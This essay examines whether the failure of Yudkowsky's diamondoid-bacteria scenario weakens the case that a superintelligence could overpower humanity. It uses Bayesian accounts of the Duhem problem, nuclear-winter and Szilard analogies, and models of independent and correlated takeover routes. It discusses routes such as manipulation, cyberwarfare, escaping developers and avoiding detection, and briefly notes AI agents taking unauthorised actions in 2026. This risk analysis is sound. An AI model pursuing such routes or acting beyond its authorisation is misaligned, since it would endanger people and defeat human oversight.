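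Barnett and colleagues mainly dispute the claim that AIs will have alien motives. They write that millions of people use AI every day and rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a friendly chatbot is very weak evidence of friendly motives, because companies train it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that this reasoning could be used to suspect anybody. A colleague who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, but we don't take the second possibility seriously without some specific sign of murder. They think a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligences can't be usefully tested.

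A similar complaint applies to capability. Everyone agrees that current AI can't overpower humanity, so its failure to do so proves nothing. When somebody finds a problem with one of the imagined methods, defenders of the argument reply that a superintelligence would use a different one. The philosopher David Thorstad has worried more generally about a retreat towards risks that are harder to check. Going from "diamondoid bacteria" to "something no human has thought of" would be a clear example.

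That pattern can also have an innocent explanation. When scientists can measure a danger, they measure it, and people stop worrying if it turns out to be small. The dangers that remain will tend to be the ones nobody can measure, even if everyone has been honest. So the retreat is a reason to look closely at the remaining dangers, but it doesn't show that they are imaginary.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a commenter called S.K. defends Yudkowsky and Soares point by point. S.K. calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an unfortunate quirk that makes his arguments look worse than they are, and suggests that AIs would be unlikely to attempt a takeover unless they knew they could succeed. The second point explains why we haven't seen an attempt. But if we should expect peaceful AIs now whether or not the theory is true, their peacefulness has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and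 is little evidence for or against the theory.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected to the insistence in Barnett and colleagues' essay that only empirical evidence counts. I agree that demanding only experiments would be too strict. Engineers can use theory to predict that a bridge will collapse before anyone drives across it. But they trust that theory because it has correctly predicted what happened to many other bridges, and the theory of superintelligence has no such record.

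Another defender told a parable about a dog in a burning room. Some observers say the fire will go out, and others say it will grow and kill the dog. As the fire grows, events keep favoring the second group over the first. But a third group says the fire will grow and the dog will somehow live, and nothing so far shows whether the second or the third group is right. The defender thought the same was true of AI. People who expected catastrophe had made plenty of testable predictions that distinguished their view from the view that general AI was impossible in our lifetimes, but none that distinguished it from the view that powerful AI would arrive and turn out well. The optimists likewise have made no testable predictions that distinguish their view from the pessimists' view.

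Being hard to test doesn't make a claim false, but as another commenter put it, we should be suspicious when somebody is very confident in a claim that is hard to check in practice. This seems to me the fairest answer to the charge that the argument can't easily be tested. One critic of MIRI, who estimated the chance of doom at under 20%, understood several people there to put it above 80%. An untested argument might justify serious worry, but I find it difficult to see how it alone could justify 80%. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) treats whether a misaligned AI would succeed as one of the open questions.

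Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through a long middle stage between harmless and unstoppable. They compare an AI at this stage to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't easily take over the world. They argue that this stage will give people time to make AI safe. If they are right about the stage, it would also let people see, before it is too late, how much power each increase in intelligence brings. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the safety measures people develop while an AI is weak still have to work the first time once it is strong. That is a serious problem for safety, but people could still measure capability during the middle stage.

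### Tests short of a takeover

Physics provides one way to test claims about what a superintelligence could do. Under titotal's post, a reader asked what, other than physical difficulty, could count as evidence that a superintelligence couldn't do something. Someone replied that setting physical difficulty aside left out most of the good arguments. They said we can be sure that an AI won't crash the Moon into the Earth. They also said that a superintelligence would face the same limits as us if somebody showed that most designs for a self-copying machine were physically impossible. But they doubted that humans could know in advance which physically possible tasks would be too hard for it to work out.

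Another reader attempted a physical argument of this kind, estimating that the atmosphere contains 10^20 moles of carbon dioxide, that turning one mole into diamond takes about 390 kilojoules, and that the Earth receives about 10^17 watts of sunlight. The reader concluded that replicators would need thousands of years to convert even 1% of the atmosphere. But those numbers give about 12 years for all the carbon dioxide, and the estimate of 10^20 moles is more than a thousand times too high, because carbon dioxide makes up only about 0.04% of the air. For the correct amount, the Earth receives enough sunlight in a few days. No machines could capture all of it, so the conversion would take longer, but energy alone doesn't rule out the scenario. An argument like this could have refuted a whole class of replicators, whatever they were made of, if the numbers had supported it.

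The other kind of test is based on what existing AI can do. If titotal is right about laboratory work, AI should advance much faster in fields that need only thought than in fields that need experiments. If Kokotajlo is right, that gap should begin to close as AI improves.

AI has improved very quickly at mathematics. The best AI score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems, was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported a score of 97.6% on a corrected version of the tier. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the results without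 such proofs could contain errors.

These results are evidence against the view that AI would never do original intellectual work, but they are weaker evidence about how much power AI could gain over the physical world. Mathematics resembles chess in that the rules are fixed and a program can make repeated attempts without waiting for physical supplies. Both titotal and Kokotajlo would expect rapid progress in mathematics.

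The best controlled evidence from a laboratory is less impressive. In a randomised trial of 153 novices, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) found that 5.2% of those with help from AI completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without it. That is about four people with AI and five without, so the trial can't show that AI made anyone worse. It could have detected a dramatic improvement, but it found none.

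The trial is relevant to the hired laboratory helper in Yudkowsky's story because, if good instructions could easily replace practical skill, the novices with AI should have done much better. But Hong and colleagues tested mid-2025 models advising beginners. We can infer little from the result about what a 2026 model could do with experienced scientists, and nothing directly about a superintelligence. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer models.

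Claims that AI has made biological discoveries are harder to interpret. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (Reuters, September 2026) describes what would be a good example of AI contributing to experimental science. But *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (New York Times, September 2026) reports that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If Claude saw something important that the group had missed in its own data, the example would support Kokotajlo. If Claude mostly put together what the group had already worked out, the example would support titotal, because the slow part was the four years in the laboratory.

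AI agents have also taken unauthorised actions in real computer systems during 2026. These incidents are some evidence about what an AI could do through a network, but not about whether it could build a molecular machine.

A better test would give successive AI systems the same difficult laboratory goal, with skilled people to carry out their instructions, and count how many rounds of experiments each system needed. If the number fell steeply from one generation to the next, titotal's bottleneck would be weakening, and we could reasonably be more confident in the capability argument even if diamondoid bacteria remained impossible. If the number barely changed while the same systems kept solving mathematics problems, that would be much better evidence for the critics than the failure of one scenario.

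## Dividing the blame between the general claim and the particular assumption

Until somebody runs a test like that, people have to decide which belief the failed scenario counts against. Yudkowsky's story assumed that a superintelligence could do extraordinary things in the physical world, and that building machines of this particular kind was one of them. If the story is wrong, at least one of these beliefs is false. His defenders blame the second, while his critics suspect the first. Philosophers of science have argued about this kind of choice for more than a century.

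### The Duhem problem

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. *The Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains that a hypothesis implies nothing about what we should observe until we add other beliefs, including beliefs about how our instruments work. A passenger who expects a train at nine and sees an empty platform may have the wrong timetable or a slow watch.

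Call the general claim T, the particular assumption A and the predicted observation O. When the prediction fails, the reasoning goes:

If T and A are both true, then O.
O is false.
Therefore T is false, or A is false, or both are.

Logic alone can't determine whether the general claim or the particular assumption is wrong, but scientists usually choose one to blame, and they often keep the general claim. When the planet Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew about every planet, which led them to Neptune. Gershman (2019) uses the case to show that rescuing a theory with a new assumption can produce a discovery. But people can also protect a false theory this way for as long as they keep thinking of new assumptions.

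### How Bayes' rule shares the blame

In 1979 the philosopher Jon Dorling argued that we can use Bayes' rule to work out when it is reasonable to protect the general claim. His example was the moon, which appears to be speeding up very slowly in its orbit. The mathematician Laplace calculated that Newton's theory explained the effect, and astronomers treated this as a triumph. In the nineteenth century the astronomer Adams found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, and the theory no longer matched the observations, but astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment. This looks like bias, because they counted the same data heavily for the theory but hardly at all against it.

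Dorling thought they were being rational. In his reconstruction, T is Newton's theory and A is the assumption that nothing, such as friction from the tides, was changing the Earth's rotation enough to matter. (If the Earth turns more slowly, our days get longer and the moon seems to go faster.) He guessed that a typical astronomer had 90% credence in T and 60% in A. If A was false, some unknown disturbance could explain the moon's motion whether or not Newton was right. If A was true, Newton's theory couldn't explain the motion, but neither could most of its rivals. Dorling gave only 2% of the credence in those rivals to theories that could. Writing E for the observed speeding up, and leaving out a factor that cancels, we get:

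P(E | T) = 0.4
P(E | not-T) = 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.02) = 0.412

The likelihood ratio is about 0.97, so credence in Newton's theory falls only from 90% to 89.7%. Credence in A falls from 60% to 0.3%. Astronomers now think that the tides do slow the Earth, so A was the right assumption to blame.

Newton's theory would have lost little even if astronomers had trusted it less than the assumption to begin with. Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, reversed the starting probabilities, giving 60% to the theory and 90% to the assumption. The theory fell only to 56%, while the assumption fell to about 7%. The theory lost so little mainly because its rivals couldn't explain the moon's speeding up either. If all of them had predicted it, the ratio would have been 0.4 and Newton's theory would have dropped from its original 90% to 78%.

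Dorling thought social scientists rarely have this protection. Marx predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. When they rose, his followers could blame a particular assumption, such as one about how much power workers had. But many rival theories had predicted the rise, so the failed prediction was still strong evidence against his theory.

In this respect the diamondoid bacteria are more like Marx's prediction than like the moon. The main rival to the capability argument is the view that intelligence can do much less with matter than Yudkowsky thinks, and anyone who holds it would have expected his scenario to fail. So if the scenario's failure barely weakens the capability argument, there must be some other reason.

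A 2001 paper by the philosopher Michael Strevens suggests one. Strevens considered evidence that tells us only that T and A aren't both true. We then delete the possibility that both are true and rescale what is left:

new P(T) = P(T) × [1 − P(A | T)] / [1 − P(T) × P(A | T)]

Here P(A | T) is the chance that the particular assumption is true if the general claim is. If that chance was small, ruling out the combination of T and A lowers the probability of T very little. For example, it would lower a 70% credence in T to 69% if P(A | T) was 5%, and to 58% if P(A | T) was 40%.

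The formula doesn't apply if we also learn why the prediction failed. If T and A are independent and a separate experiment shows that A is false, credence in T should stay at 70%, because A's falsity already accounts for the failed prediction.

### Objections to the Bayesian answer

The philosopher Deborah Mayo doesn't think any of this solves Duhem's problem. In *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (1997), she compares Dorling's method to homework in which students already know the answer and have to find numbers that produce it. If we swap the theory and the assumption in his calculation, the same arithmetic leads us to blame Newton's theory. The numbers may describe what astronomers believed, but they don't show that they were right to believe it.

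Mayo also objects to the figure for how probable the result is if the theory is false. "The theory is false" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate what they would all predict. The capability argument raises the same difficulty, because it could be false in many different ways.

Dorling argued in his defence that his conclusion didn't need exact numbers. He thought astronomers' credence in A might have been anywhere from a little under a half to about 99%, and A would have taken most of the blame throughout that range. That answers the suspicion that he had tuned the figures, but doesn't show that the beliefs behind them were justified. Even Hartmann (2024), who defends Bayesian methods, doubts that Dorling's reconstruction would have impressed the philosopher and historian of science Imre Lakatos. Hartmann thinks Bayesian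 methods are more useful for analysing scientific reasoning than for explaining its history.

Mayo proposes testing the assumption separately instead. Scientists who blame the tides should have to find evidence about the tides, however much they trust Newton. This seems right, and it is compatible with Bayes' rule, because the calculation shows which quantities matter and separate tests are the best way to estimate them.

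The evidence about diamondoid machines partly meets Mayo's standard. The simulations that titotal reviewed are separate evidence against the assumption about diamond, but they are little help in judging how much a superintelligence could do with other materials. If titotal is also right that nobody can speed up laboratory work, that counts directly against the capability argument. Readers of titotal's post will arrive at a likelihood ratio close to 1 if they mostly remember the chemistry, and a lower one if the argument about laboratories impressed them more.

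### Starting from 70%

Suppose a reader has 70% credence in the capability argument before hearing that the scenario has failed (the numbers in this example are illustrative). Her odds are 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33.

A critic tells her that the scenario had a 60% chance of failing if the capability argument is true and a 90% chance if it is false. The second figure is below 100% because reviewers might find nothing wrong with the chemistry of a plan even if no AI could carry it out. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, so her odds fall to 1.56 and her credence to about 61%.

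A defender puts the chance of failure at 95% if the argument is true and 100% if it is false. The ratio is now 0.95, so her odds fall to 2.22 and her credence only to about 69%. Strevens's formula gave the same result when the particular assumption had a 5% chance of being true.

The critic and the defender use the same rule and start from the same credence, so they disagree only about the ratio. A critic who says "I expected this" has given only the second of the two probabilities in that ratio, and still has to explain why someone who accepts the capability argument should have expected anything different.

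The first probability matters more because it limits how far the reader's confidence in the argument can fall. The chance of failure if the argument is false can't be more than 100%, so the ratio can't be lower than the chance of failure if the argument is true. If she agrees that the scenario had a 95% chance of failing even if superintelligence is as powerful as Yudkowsky believes, her confidence can't fall below 69%, whatever the critic says about the other probability. If she puts the first probability at 60% instead, her confidence could fall as far as 58%.

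Most of the dispute therefore depends on how likely this scenario was to fail even if the capability argument is true. Kokotajlo thinks failure was very likely. But Yudkowsky offered the scenario as a lower bound, and someone who believed him would have thought it unlikely to fail. If that person put the chance of failure at 20% given that the argument is true and 90% given that it is false, their confidence in the argument would fall from 70% to about 34%. The critics' ratio also makes more sense if whatever stopped the diamond machines would hinder many other routes.

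The defender gives the scenario a 100% chance of failing if the capability argument is false, so the scenario's survival would have proved the argument. Few people would have accepted that in 2022. The defender can avoid this problem by lowering the 100% to, say, 99%, which hardly changes the result.

### The Kuwait oil fires

In the early 1980s the astronomer Carl Sagan and several colleagues, including Richard Turco and Paul Crutzen, proposed the theory of nuclear winter. They argued that a large nuclear war would start enormous fires, whose smoke would block the sun. As Discover (1992) described the theory, heat from the fires would carry the smoke upwards, then sunlight would warm the black particles and lift them further, which scientists call self-lofting. If the smoke reached the stratosphere, above the rain clouds, it could stay there for months. The resulting cold might kill far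 more people than the bombs.

In January 1991, as war began in the Gulf, people feared that Iraqi troops would set fire to Kuwait's oil wells. Sagan said on American television that he and his colleagues expected effects very similar to those of the Tambora eruption of 1815, which caused "the year without a summer" and widespread crop failures. A week later, an opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (1991) warned that the smoke could endanger the food supplies of hundreds of millions of people, at least in South Asia, though it called this uncertain. The Dallas Morning News (1992), in *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday*, attributed the article to Sagan and reported that he had expected that the fires could demonstrate the nuclear winter theory.

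This forecast depended on particular assumptions about how much smoke the fires would make, how black it would be and how high it would rise. Other scientists got milder results. Richard Small, an atmospheric scientist in California, assumed less smoke and predicted that most of it would rise only two miles. British and German teams predicted local cooling and no effect on the Asian monsoon.

Iraqi troops went on to damage or destroy 749 wells, tanks and refineries, and set 610 of them alight. From May to June 1991, scientists flew through the smoke in two research aircraft. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke reported the results in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (1992):

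- The fires produced about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, roughly a twentieth of what some worst-case forecasts had predicted.
- The smoke was paler than expected. Some plumes were even white, because salty water had come up with the oil.
- Sunlight did lift the smoke a little, but the aircraft never found any above about 6 kilometres. The stratosphere began at about 13.
- The particles attracted water, so clouds and rain probably removed most of them within days.

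The mechanism Sagan had described did operate near the fires. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80% of the sunlight in parts of the Gulf, and Discover reported that temperatures in Kuwait were sometimes 20 degrees Fahrenheit below normal. But Hobbs and Radke concluded that the global effects were probably insignificant. The monsoon came as usual. Sagan later admitted in *The Demon-Haunted World* that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and "Asia was spared", according to a passage quoted on the book-swapping site PaperBackSwap.

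Most of the blame went to the particular assumptions. The Dallas Morning News said the failure didn't show that the nuclear winter theory was wrong. According to Discover, some researchers thought they would have to revise the figures for smoke and self-lofting, but that the basic theory would stand.

They had a good reason for this besides loyalty to the theory. Turco pointed out that the Kuwait fires made less than 1% as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war would, and a row of burning oil wells isn't much like a burning city. Even if the theory was right, there was a considerable chance that these fires would not affect the world's climate. So the likelihood ratio was probably not far below 1.

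The Kuwait fires still gave some reason to doubt the nuclear winter theory. Turco had used scaled-down versions of the same methods for Kuwait, so an error in that forecast could also be an error in the nuclear one. Hobbs and Radke found a likely example in the assumption that burning petroleum turns about 6% of the fuel into soot. The combined plumes in Kuwait gave less than 1%, and two burning pools of oil, which are more like what a nuclear war would produce, gave 1.6% and 2.8%. Nuclear winter calculations had petroleum supplying about 34% of all the soot. If 2.2%, the midpoint of the two pools, is more accurate, the estimate of total soot falls by about a fifth. This is a rough calculation from only two pools, but it suggests that the theory needed to be corrected rather than rejected.

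Later work supports this division of the blame. A 2007 study re-examined the Kuwait fires with newer computer models and found that single plumes like the ones there couldn't lift smoke into the stratosphere, but that fires covering a large area could. In *Nuclear Winter Update*, the blogger Stephen Schiff cites a 2020 paper that used satellite data to follow smoke from Canadian forest fires into the stratosphere. So self-lofting can carry smoke that high under some conditions, even though it didn't over Kuwait. Schiff also cites a newer simulation in which a war between the United States and Russia still produced a nuclear winter.

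None of this has settled how bad the effects of a nuclear war would be. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) found major uncertainties and missing data at every stage, from the war itself to its effects, and recommended that researchers compare their models systematically. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided. The theory survived the failure in Kuwait in 1991, but that doesn't prove it true.

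In Kuwait, scientists could measure the soot, its colour and its height separately, so they could say which assumptions had failed. People who study superintelligence can do this for some of the chemistry of diamondoid bacteria, but they can't yet measure how much a superintelligence would shorten laboratory work. Defenders of the capability argument therefore have less justification for blaming only the assumption about diamond than Turco had for blaming the smoke.

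### Szilard's chain reaction

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard was right that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, although his first examples failed. In 1933 he realised that if some element released more than one neutron each time a neutron struck it, the reaction could keep itself going and release enormous amounts of energy. He applied for a patent without knowing which element would work. He first thought of beryllium and later hoped indium would work, but neither can sustain a chain reaction.

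By December 1938 Szilard was so discouraged that he told the British Admiralty there was no longer much point in maintaining his patent, which it was keeping secret. That same month, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence in Berlin that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Within a few months, Szilard and Walter Zinn had detected the extra neutrons in New York. A team led by Enrico Fermi started the first reactor in Chicago in December 1942.

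In Duhem's terms, T was the claim that some element could sustain a chain reaction, and A was the assumption that beryllium was the one. With about 90 elements to choose from, A was unlikely to be true, so its failure should hardly have reduced confidence in T. Repeated failures were stronger evidence against T, and Szilard was reasonable to lose some confidence by 1938, even though he was about to be proved right. The splitting of uranium also surprised nearly everyone, which fits Kokotajlo's view that a bad first guess is little evidence of what further research will find.

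These two cases show that a general claim can survive the failure of a prominent example, but they were chosen rather than sampled, so they don't show how often this happens. Szilard's case is famous largely because he turned out to be right, and it is easy to find people who reasoned the same way and were wrong. For centuries, inventors of perpetual motion machines blamed each failure on a detail of the design and kept believing that another arrangement would work. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped examining their proposals.

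The inventors' general claim was false, and physicists eventually explained why with the law that no machine can produce energy from nothing. No such law ruled out Szilard's claim, and a single experiment with uranium could show that he was right. Nobody knows of a law that would prevent a superintelligence from overpowering humanity, and nobody has an experiment like Szilard's to show that this is possible.

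## What remains when one route is removed

Defenders of the capability argument have no experiment like Szilard's, but they have more than one route to takeover. A superintelligence wouldn't need diamondoid bacteria if it could use an engineered disease, seize weapons, or make people depend on it too much to switch it off. It needs only one method that works, so ruling one out may only slightly reduce its overall chance of success. The size of the reduction depends on whether whatever blocks one route also blocks the others.

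### Five independent routes

Let p1 be the probability that one route would work if a superintelligence tried it, p2 the probability for another, and so on up to pn. If the routes are independent, so that learning about one tells us nothing about the rest, we can multiply their chances of failure to get the chance that they all fail. Whatever is left is the chance that at least one works:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)

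Suppose there are five routes with a 30% chance each. (The probabilities in this section are illustrative unless they come with somebody's name.) Each has a 70% chance of failing:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.168
1 − 0.168 = 83.2%

If diamondoid bacteria turn out to be impossible, four routes remain:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.240
1 − 0.240 = 76.0%

A route with a 30% chance of working has gone, but the total has fallen by only 7.2 percentage points. That is because losing a route changes the outcome only if it would have worked and all the others would have failed:

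fall = p1 × (1 − p2)…(1 − pn) = 0.3 × 0.240 = 7.2%

The fall would be larger if the failed route was the strongest, which depends on how Yudkowsky came to choose it.

This calculation suggests that refuting one example hardly matters, especially when the list is long, but most of the confidence it gives comes from assuming that the routes are independent. With twenty independent routes at 30% each, the chance that at least one works is 99.9%, and removing one makes almost no difference. That figure should make us suspicious, because nobody can become 99.9% sure that a superintelligence would beat humanity just by listing twenty methods that each have a fair chance of failing.

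### When routes fail together

Routes to takeover probably aren't independent. An engineered disease and a molecular machine both require laboratory work, and almost any plan is easier if people are easy to deceive. A shared factor is an unknown fact that makes many routes easier or harder at once.

Suppose the world is either permissive or restrictive. In a permissive world, good planning gets an AI past most practical obstacles, and each route has a 55% chance of working. In a restrictive world, those obstacles yield only to slow trial and error, and each route has a 5% chance. Someone who thinks the two kinds of world equally likely still gives each route a 30% chance, exactly as before. But the total is different:

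Permissive: 1 − 0.45^5 = 98.2%
Restrictive: 1 − 0.95^5 = 22.6%
Average: 60.4%

The total is well below 83.2% because the routes tend to succeed in the same worlds. In a permissive world, several routes are likely to work even though one would be enough, and in a restrictive world, usually none works.

Now suppose one route fails. The chance of that was 45% in a permissive world and 95% in a restrictive one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.45 / 0.95, or about 0.47. The odds that the world is permissive started at 1 and fall to 0.47, which is a credence of 32.14%. Four routes remain:

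Permissive: 1 − 0.45^4 = 95.90%
Restrictive: 1 − 0.95^4 = 18.55%
New total: (0.3214 × 95.90%) + (0.6786 × 18.55%) = 43.4%

The total has fallen by 17 points. Only about 3 of those points come from losing one route, since four routes would still give 57.2% if the two kinds of world had stayed equally likely. The other 14 points come from treating the failure as evidence against the remaining routes, which lowers the probability of each from 30% to about 21%.

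How far the total should fall therefore depends on why the project failed. If diamond tools stick to each other because of some peculiarity of carbon, they would stick in either kind of world, and the total should fall only to 57.2%. If experiments kept going wrong in ways theorists hadn't foreseen, the total should fall further, because that is more likely in a restrictive world. The research titotal reviewed contains some problems of each kind.

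The difference grows as more routes fail:

| Routes that have failed | Total if independent | Total with the shared factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83.2% | 60.4% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 43.4% |
| 2 | 65.7% | 28.3% |
| 3 | 51.0% | 16.5% |
| 4 | 30.0% | 7.4% |

After three failures, someone who wrongly assumed independence would still think that the AI was slightly more likely than not to succeed.

The shared factor in the example is very strong, since each route is eleven times as likely to work in one kind of world as in the other. If the figures were 35% and 25% instead, one failure would lower the total from 82.3% to 74.8%, about as much as if the routes were independent. So to show that one failure should matter much, a critic has to argue both that the routes share a factor and that it makes a big difference to whether they work.

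### Many routes, or a chain of steps

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, thinks catastrophe fills most of the space of outcomes and survival is the small target. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, written under his forum name, So8res (2022), he complained that some readers thought he saw catastrophe as the small target, which humanity would somehow manage to hit. He put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. "Disjunctive" in the title describes claims of the form "A or B or C", which are true if any one of the parts is true.

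Soares's list, though, consists of things that have to go right for us to survive rather than weapons, and includes finding good technical solutions and coordinating around the world. Ruling out diamondoid bacteria makes none of these easier. But the list is only frightening if a misaligned AI would win, which the diamondoid story was supposed to help establish. A commenter objected that Soares treated an AI victory as nearly certain without stating it as a premise.

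Soares admits that his requirements are correlated, because they all depend on how competent humanity is. So however many problems he lists, the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about our competence. The same reasoning applies to lists of attacks. If no route could work in a restrictive world, rather than each having a 5% chance, adding routes could never raise the total chance of success above 50%, the chance that the world is permissive.

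MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses "disjunctive" to describe the advantages an AI might have over humans. It argues that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans if it had any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. This is a reason to expect very capable AI even if some forecasts about its development are wrong, but it doesn't establish how much such an AI could accomplish in a laboratory.

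The researcher Kaj Sotala offers something closer to a list of routes in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018). He warned that concentrating on one story makes people overlook others and invites the fair criticism that the story depends on too many specific details. He suggested asking separately how the AI becomes dangerous, how it gets free of its developers, and whether there is one AI or many, then combining the answers.

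Some of his answers need neither a superintelligence nor an escape. An AI might be dangerous with only a few "crucial capabilities", such as skill at cyberwarfare or manipulating people. Its owners might release it deliberately, to make more money or because they trusted it. Or it might stay confined, officially only advising a company, while employees followed all its advice because it had never been wrong and nobody wanted to risk their job by disagreeing.

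An earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), listed four ways in which AIs could gain a decisive advantage over humans. Sotala noted that they weren't mutually exclusive, since an AI that had gathered power gradually might later find a way to become much more powerful. But compatible routes aren't necessarily independent, because the same fact may leave both open or both closed.

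Critics tend to examine each route, as titotal did with diamondoid machines, and find a chain of steps that must all succeed. One forum commenter said that takeover stories rarely cover enough of these practical steps. An AI would need materials and a good laboratory, and people might fight back, hide or cut off its power. The commenter accepted that an AI could have many ways to attack us, but said that we also have many ways to defend ourselves. A large share of the plans might also fail for the same reasons, so an AI might gain little by considering more of them.

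Both descriptions can be right at once. Suppose every route has to pass through the same step, such as avoiding detection for long enough, and call the probability of that step s. If p1 to pn now assume that the common step has succeeded, the chance that the AI wins is:

P(AI wins) = s × [1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − pn)]

If s is 50% and there are five routes at 30% each, the AI has a 41.6% chance of success. Losing one route lowers this to 38.0%, but losing the common step lowers it to zero. A critic who finds a flaw in one scenario should therefore ask whether the flaw is specific to that scenario. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that blocking an essential step can reduce the risk from one pathway, but that we also have to examine alternative routes and shared vulnerabilities before judging the overall risk.

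### Wen's expectation and Kokotajlo's reply

In a comment on titotal's post, Jessica Wen asked for breakdowns of other doom stories and expected more of them to fail on engineering grounds. She was in effect guessing that the stories have a strong shared factor.

Kokotajlo said he would like to see such breakdowns too, but she was drawing the wrong conclusion from this one. He claimed only that Yudkowsky's bad guess is "very little evidence" that nanotechnology is impossible for a million superintelligences working for a year, which is a narrower claim than the phrase suggests when quoted alone. He compared nanotechnology to heavier-than-air flight, which someone in the nineteenth century could have predicted without knowing how to build an aeroplane.

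This reply works against someone who thinks nanotechnology is impossible, but Wen had instead asked whether other scenarios contain similar obstacles. We can't infer the answer from Yudkowsky's being an amateur. Kokotajlo could answer her by saying that a million superintelligences would get past every kind of engineering obstacle, so the world is permissive for them. But that restates the assumption in dispute without giving a new reason to believe it.

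The comparison with flight also helps him less than it seems to. People in the nineteenth century knew from birds that something heavier than air could fly. We likewise know from living cells that matter can copy itself, but we have no example of a machine that greatly outperforms cells, or of a mind that has taken over a civilisation.

Wen's inference should still reach only as far as the obstacle does. Slow experiments would hinder an AI that needed a new material or a new organism, but not one that broke into computers or talked people into things. Suppose that three of the five routes need new physical technology and share the permissive or restrictive factor, while the other two are independent of it, with a 30% chance each. The total starts at 76.8%:

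Chance that all three physical routes fail: (0.45^3 + 0.95^3) / 2 = 0.474
Chance that the other two fail: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
Total: 1 − (0.474 × 0.49) = 76.8%

If one of the physical routes fails, the credence that the world is permissive falls to 32.14% as before, and the total falls to 66.8%:

Chance that both remaining physical routes fail: (0.3214 × 0.45^2) + (0.6786 × 0.95^2) = 0.6775
Total: 1 − (0.6775 × 0.49) = 66.8%

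The fall of 10 points lies between the 7 points for independent routes and the 17 points when all five share the factor.

A mixture like this seems more realistic than either extreme. Sotala points out that someone who controls a nuclear arsenal could start a third world war without being unusually intelligent, so some enormous harms require no new science. But the routes that avoid laboratories may also share a factor, because several of them will become harder if people turn out to be good at noticing manipulation and refusing to cooperate.

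We can find out how much the routes share by examining the others, as Wen asked. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale set out to do this through a series of posts about how someone with much more advanced AI than their rivals might achieve world domination. Pimpale planned to assess how plausible it is that anyone could use each pathway.

### RAND's study of extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, took up a similar task in its May 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who led the study, described it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, were all sceptical. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis, which was that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out for anyone to describe a scenario in which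 AI is conclusively an extinction threat.

They set a demanding standard. The collapse of society didn't count, nor did the death of most of humanity, because they were interested only in scenarios that left no survivors. They also ignored the question of whether an AI would want to kill us and asked only whether it could. They chose three threats that people already regard as possible causes of extinction, and worked through how an AI might exploit each. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the conclusions:

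- **Nuclear war:** they found no plausible way for an AI to overcome the existing constraints and cause extinction.
- **Engineered pathogens:** they couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.
- **Deliberate heating of the climate:** they considered this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

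Vermeer wrote that none of this could happen by accident and that an AI would face immense difficulties on every route. His team identified four requirements, and an AI would need to meet all four to succeed. It would have to aim for human extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after humans were gone. Vermeer nevertheless thought that somebody could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps without meaning to. He concluded that the idea of AI killing everyone isn't absurd, but that the possibility doesn't justify stopping AI development and giving up its benefits.

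Wen's expectation does fairly well here, since the team found serious practical obstacles on every route it examined. But only one of the three routes failed outright, mainly because humans are so numerous and widely scattered. That has little to do with the trouble physicists had placing carbon atoms on diamond, so it is weak evidence that a single factor caused both failures. The size and spread of the population also matter much less to an AI seeking control than to one trying to kill everyone. The study provides no evidence about Yudkowsky's own route, because Vermeer mentioned nanotechnology only as something other people expect a superintelligence to use.

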